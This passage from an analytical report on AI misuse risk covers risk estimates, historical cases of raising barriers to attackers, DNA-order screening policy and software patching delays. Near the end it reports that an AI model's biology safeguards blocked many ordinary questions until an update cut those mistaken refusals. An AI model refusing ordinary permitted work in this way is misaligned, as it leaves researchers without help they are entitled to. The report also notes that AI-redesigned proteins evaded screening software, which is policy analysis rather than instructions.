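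Neither calculation accounts for how defenders would respond. Righetti deliberately estimates the risk before any new safeguards, so that governments and companies can judge what safeguards would be worth. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. When they test this assumption by letting defensive AI cancel half of the added harm from simple crimes, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Both results are best read as estimates of the risk if nobody responds. They are useful for deciding how much to spend on a response, but are likely too high as forecasts.

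Many of these estimates also share sources, so three similar ones may contain little more information than one. Righetti used the survey to choose his numbers, and his reviewers then read his report. SaferAI's experts heard one another's arguments before giving their second estimate, and Anterola and colleagues borrowed SaferAI's figures. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also pull people towards whichever number they heard first.

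In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the field's unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is. The methods come largely from nuclear engineering, where analysts could list the ways a reactor might fail. A general-purpose AI has too many possible uses for anyone to make such a list. Several of the paper's contributors are risk modellers at SaferAI, describing the limits of their own methods.

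One proposal is to make more use of Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These can represent dependence between steps, and analysts can update them with new evidence. But Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them, and the networks need many. A chain of seven steps needs seven probabilities, or 84 if these differ for three kinds of attacker, two levels of AI and two levels of defence.

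Jackson and colleagues also want institutions that keep risk models up to date after publication. With open weights, though, the developer can act only on the estimate made before release. Anterola and colleagues put the harm from open release at $135.8 billion a year, twice the $67.9 billion for public access through a company's servers. They say the factor of two is their own unsourced assumption.

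## Cases in which a barrier was raised or lowered

The numerical models above mostly leave out how defenders respond. In several real cases, someone changed a single link in a chain and researchers measured what happened next. The oldest cases come from airport security, drug enforcement and spam. The newest cases involve defenders reacting to AI and have produced few results so far.

### Airport metal detectors

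American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found that hijackings then became far rarer. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources, much as firms do. If one kind of attack required more resources, a group would carry out more attacks of similar kinds.

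*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It statistically related each kind of attack to the recent history of the others, and estimated how each changed when a policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but barricade sieges, kidnappings and assassinations all increased. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had already found the same shift towards other kinds of hostage-taking, and had also found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism.

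Even so, in another paper, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged the detectors more successful than extra security for American embassies, tougher anti-terrorism laws or the 1986 air strike on Libya.

Airport checkpoints reduced hijackings partly by discouraging people from trying. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackings before 1986, found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made hijackers more likely to be caught. In the formula for yearly harm, the checkpoints lowered both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeded, so a barrier that only stopped people after they had started would have prevented less harm.

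Whether the switch to other attacks cancelled the benefit depends on how much harm each kind does, not just on the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detectors prevent ten hijackings a year, each with 100 hostages, and the hijackers instead carry out ten kidnappings of one person each. The number of attacks stays the same, but the number of hostages falls from 1,000 to ten. If the hijackers turn to assassination instead, more people may die than before.

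The evidence for this switch is also weaker than its frequent use as an example suggests. Nobody assigned detectors to airports at random, and terrorism changed in many other ways during the 1970s. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations. It accepts that detectors reduce hijackings but says only that terrorists "may" shift to other attacks.

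### Two suppliers of a drug ingredient

Illegal methamphetamine producers in the United States once got their main ingredient from companies that sold it legally. A change in the law ended a record-keeping exemption and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) cancel a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appeared to have provided more than half of the producers' supply.

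*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found a large effect. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among arrestees by 55%. There was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price spike ended within a few months. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes the study's conclusion that the episode was possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting a major drug, but that the improvement in health and the drop in drug arrests were temporary. According to the study, the approach succeeded because a few sellers dominated the ingredient market, and it would probably not work as well for cocaine or heroin.

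Later controls had a similar result over a longer period. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that state laws restricting over-the-counter medicines used as ingredients cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures that show American production falling by 56% between 2010 and 2015. But Mexico had become the main supplier. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and purity rose from 56% to 92%.

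*The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* explains that Mexican producers also changed their method to one that worked on a larger scale and gave a purer product. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine available in the United States came from this method. The controls did make one route harder, and an analyst who counted American laboratories would have called them a success. Buyers, however, ended up with a cheaper and stronger drug. (The controls may not have caused all of this, since Mexican producers might have expanded anyway.)

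Of these cases, the 1995 closures come closest to the reverse of removing a bottleneck. They suddenly made one step in an easy chain hard, and output collapsed. Producers then needed months to find other sources and years to build a better route. A delay of months might help a defender facing a new AI capability, provided that a more durable defense was ready by the end of it.

### Banks that served spam sellers

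A handful of banks handled payments for most goods advertised by spam. Brand owners and card networks later tried to stop these payments, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the results.

The argument for choosing this link was that it was slow and expensive to replace. A seller who lost a web address could get another within minutes for a few dollars, but one who lost a bank could spend weeks finding a new one and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank was holding against refunds. In slides on the economics of spam, Stefan Savage, who worked on both payment studies, describes looking for the resource with the "highest switching cost for adversary". Savage (2013) also puts profit at 16.3% of revenue, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would eliminate it.

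The researchers placed 676 orders with 25 networks of online pharmacies and 15 networks selling counterfeit software, and 429 went through. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints that brand owners made to card networks about sellers' accounts. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The table shows what happened on the researchers' next orders after an account stopped working.

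| Next orders | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks, but the table is weak evidence that they pushed sellers out of business, since the last row hardly differs. Among pharmacies, the share with no further successful orders was lower after complaints, at 13% against 18%. Among software sellers it was higher, at 38% against 18%, but the 38% is only six of 16 accounts, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine.

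Other evidence makes the software result more convincing. In late November 2011, one network told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Within weeks, someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software networks had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit the closures to a single manufacturer, which went after every network at once and complained about each new account as soon as it appeared, so no bank could expect to profit from such a client. The pharmacies faced less thorough action and had more money to adapt with.

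Sellers adapted in several ways. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint. Many pharmacies mislabelled their transactions. When the study began in 2010, nearly 90% of transactions carried the correct code, but in its last two months about 70% carried a false one. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, which also drove away customers. One pharmacy's advertiser said only about 10% of orders were now being completed.

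McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that had built systems to detect investigators' test purchases and shared blacklists with one another. Investigators need a successful test purchase to identify the bank, so each improvement in the sellers' filtering makes the next complaint harder to file.

Sellers could also change how they took payment, but their customers didn't always follow. Software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) found the same with vDOS, a service that flooded websites with traffic for paying customers. When researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments, vDOS switched to Bitcoin. A leaked database covering two years showed that customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch too. The change depended on thousands of customers who found Bitcoin inconvenient, an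 obstacle that a lone attacker who needs no customers would not face.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can order synthetic DNA by post, and many suppliers screen both the order and the customer. These checks come between planning a biological attack and carrying it out.

AI has already weakened the check once, at least on a computer. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) found that proteins redesigned with AI could escape the screening software, and that a patch restored most of the detection. Software is the easiest part of this link to change, because a company can update its own without waiting for a law. But the patch only helps with orders screened by the updated software, and some redesigned proteins can still escape it.

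Getting suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders at all has been slower. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening system to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers produced screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and the rest of the system followed in what the review calls reactive steps.

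Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, still calls the arrangement largely an "honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a supplier that skips it may win the sale. His company would gain from a law that put the same costs on its competitors, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

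In April 2024 the American government began to tie research funding to the screening of synthetic DNA orders. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the American health agency ASPR, recipients of federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. However, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that they could choose their own screening software, and that further changes would take effect on 13 October 2026.

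The process then stalled. On 5 May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days later, the American senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask what had happened, since it was unclear whether a new framework existed. From October, the old framework would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble something on a government list. Eleven days before that deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

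The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, sets out the main provisions:

- Federally funded scientists may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
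- Suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to beat their defences.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

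The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order that called for it. That delay is at least four times AISI's estimate of the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Even then, large gaps will remain. The rules bind people who take federal money, so they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI expects that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

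*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting in *Science*, includes several scientists' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and does not address other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whichever route an attacker took.

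Coverage matters so much because attackers can choose their supplier. Suppose, hypothetically, that screened suppliers handle 80% of orders and stop 95% of the dangerous ones they receive. Screening would stop 76% of all dangerous orders if attackers chose suppliers at random, but none if every attacker could find a supplier that didn't screen. Better screening software wouldn't help in the second case, whereas extending the same screening to the remaining 20% of orders would stop 95% of dangerous orders in both.

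Two bills before Congress would extend screening of DNA orders beyond federally funded buyers. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have urged the government to make screening universal, according to Hindustan Times. They have an interest in this, since strong screening makes it easier to argue that their own models are safe to release. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may also adopt American requirements to keep selling to American customers. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

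Nobody can yet say how many attacks the new rules will prevent, because known attempts are so rare that even a very effective rule might have no measurable effect for decades. NIST's tests should at least show how often screening software catches what it is supposed to, and nobody knows that much about most links in a biological attack.

### Flaws that AI finds in software

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The defenders had about four months before an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark.

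Defenders still have to fix each flaw and get the fix installed, so a model that speeds up only the finding moves the delay to the next stage. Suppose a model finds 200 flaws in its first month and the maintainers can fix 20 a month. After four months, 120 remain unfixed. Finding another 200 would not help the defenders, and would leave more flaws for an attacker with a similar model to rediscover. If AI also let the maintainers work five times as fast, they would fix the first 200 in two months.

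Installation then takes further time. Assume that the average delay is 63 days, the industry figure used earlier, and that some owners are quick while others are very slow, so that the unpatched share falls exponentially. If attackers get a comparable model four months after defenders do, the share of machines still exposed at that point depends on when the fix came out:

| Fix released | Machines still exposed when attackers catch up |
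|---|---|
| Immediately | 14% |
| After two months | 38% |
| After three months | 62% |

A useful measure of what defenders achieved with a head start is the share of the flaws they found that most users had patched by the time a comparable model became widely available. The number of flaws found is a poor measure. A company that updates its own servers, or a browser that updates itself, could reach a high share within weeks, but industrial equipment that owners can't easily shut down will take much longer.

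Attackers can also switch to unfixed flaws, so even a thorough clean-up of the most important programs would move some attacks to other programs. The clean-up would still help, because an attacker pushed from a widely used operating system to an obscure office program has fewer possible victims.

### Safeguards on hosted models, and Britain's laboratory

AI companies can change their own safeguards faster than any other barrier in the chain. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with biology safeguards so strict that they blocked many ordinary questions. Hindustan Times reports that an update in August 2026 cut those mistaken refusals by about 85%, and that in September the company began giving vetted life scientists more access.

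Anthropic lowered this barrier deliberately and with good reason, since researchers had lost access to useful help. It could presumably raise the barrier again just as quickly if it saw signs of misuse.

Britain has funded slower defences. In autumn 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and look to give the lab access to its models. The lab is part of a wider £165 million national initiative. Its two aims are to speed up research into diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

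The money has produced no measured results yet. Vaccine research is unlikely to respond to any particular AI model within months. The second aim could bring quicker results, for instance if researchers found a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards that its developer could fix at once.

### Links that can move within months

| Link | Time before it changed | Measured effect | Did attackers switch? |
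|---|---|---|---|
| Airport metal detectors | Effective once installed in 1973 | Far fewer hijackings | Probably, to kidnapping and assassination |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Immediate once the DEA closed the suppliers | Price tripled for a few months | Yes, to new sources and methods |
| Spam sellers' bank accounts | Usually within 30 days of a complaint | Most moved bank, and many software sellers closed | Yes, but many customers did not follow |
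| Rules on DNA orders | 29 months from order to full effect | None yet | Not yet known |
| Installing software fixes | About 63 days on average | Depends on how many owners install them | Possible, to unfixed flaws |

In the fast changes, one organisation or a very small number controlled the link and already had the authority to act. The DEA could cancel a registration, Visa could fine a bank, and an AI company can update its safeguards without anyone else's permission. Links controlled by many separate owners, such as software patching, change more slowly. Links that need new rules, public money or replacement equipment change slowest.

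In the payment campaign, defenders could act within thirty days only after more than a year of preparation. Brand owners and payment companies began negotiating in mid to late 2010, Visa changed its rules in June 2011, and the most effective complaints started that November. If a new AI model had created the problem and defenders had started from nothing, several more models would have come out before the first account closed.

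Defenders can shorten the delay by making the slow decisions in advance. A government could authorize an agency to tighten DNA screening as soon as a test shows that a model has got past it, instead of writing a new policy each time. NTI wants Congress to require a review of the screening rules every two years, an improvement on the present policy's four. But several generations of AI models appear within two years, so routine reviews would need a faster procedure alongside them.

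A quick change also does little good if it doesn't last. Closing two suppliers had an immediate effect that faded within months, while the software manufacturer kept complaining until its targets gave up. Such persistence takes staff and money long after the original alarm, and it works best where the attacker has few alternatives.

A developer's safeguards on a hosted model can protect against misuse for part of the time until slower defences are ready. If the model is open-weight, the only protection during that time comes from barriers the developer doesn't control. For example, if a company published an open-weight model in November 2026 that was very good at helping people plan biological attacks, it would be available 11 months before the new American rules on DNA orders took full effect, and those rules would still not cover privately funded buyers.
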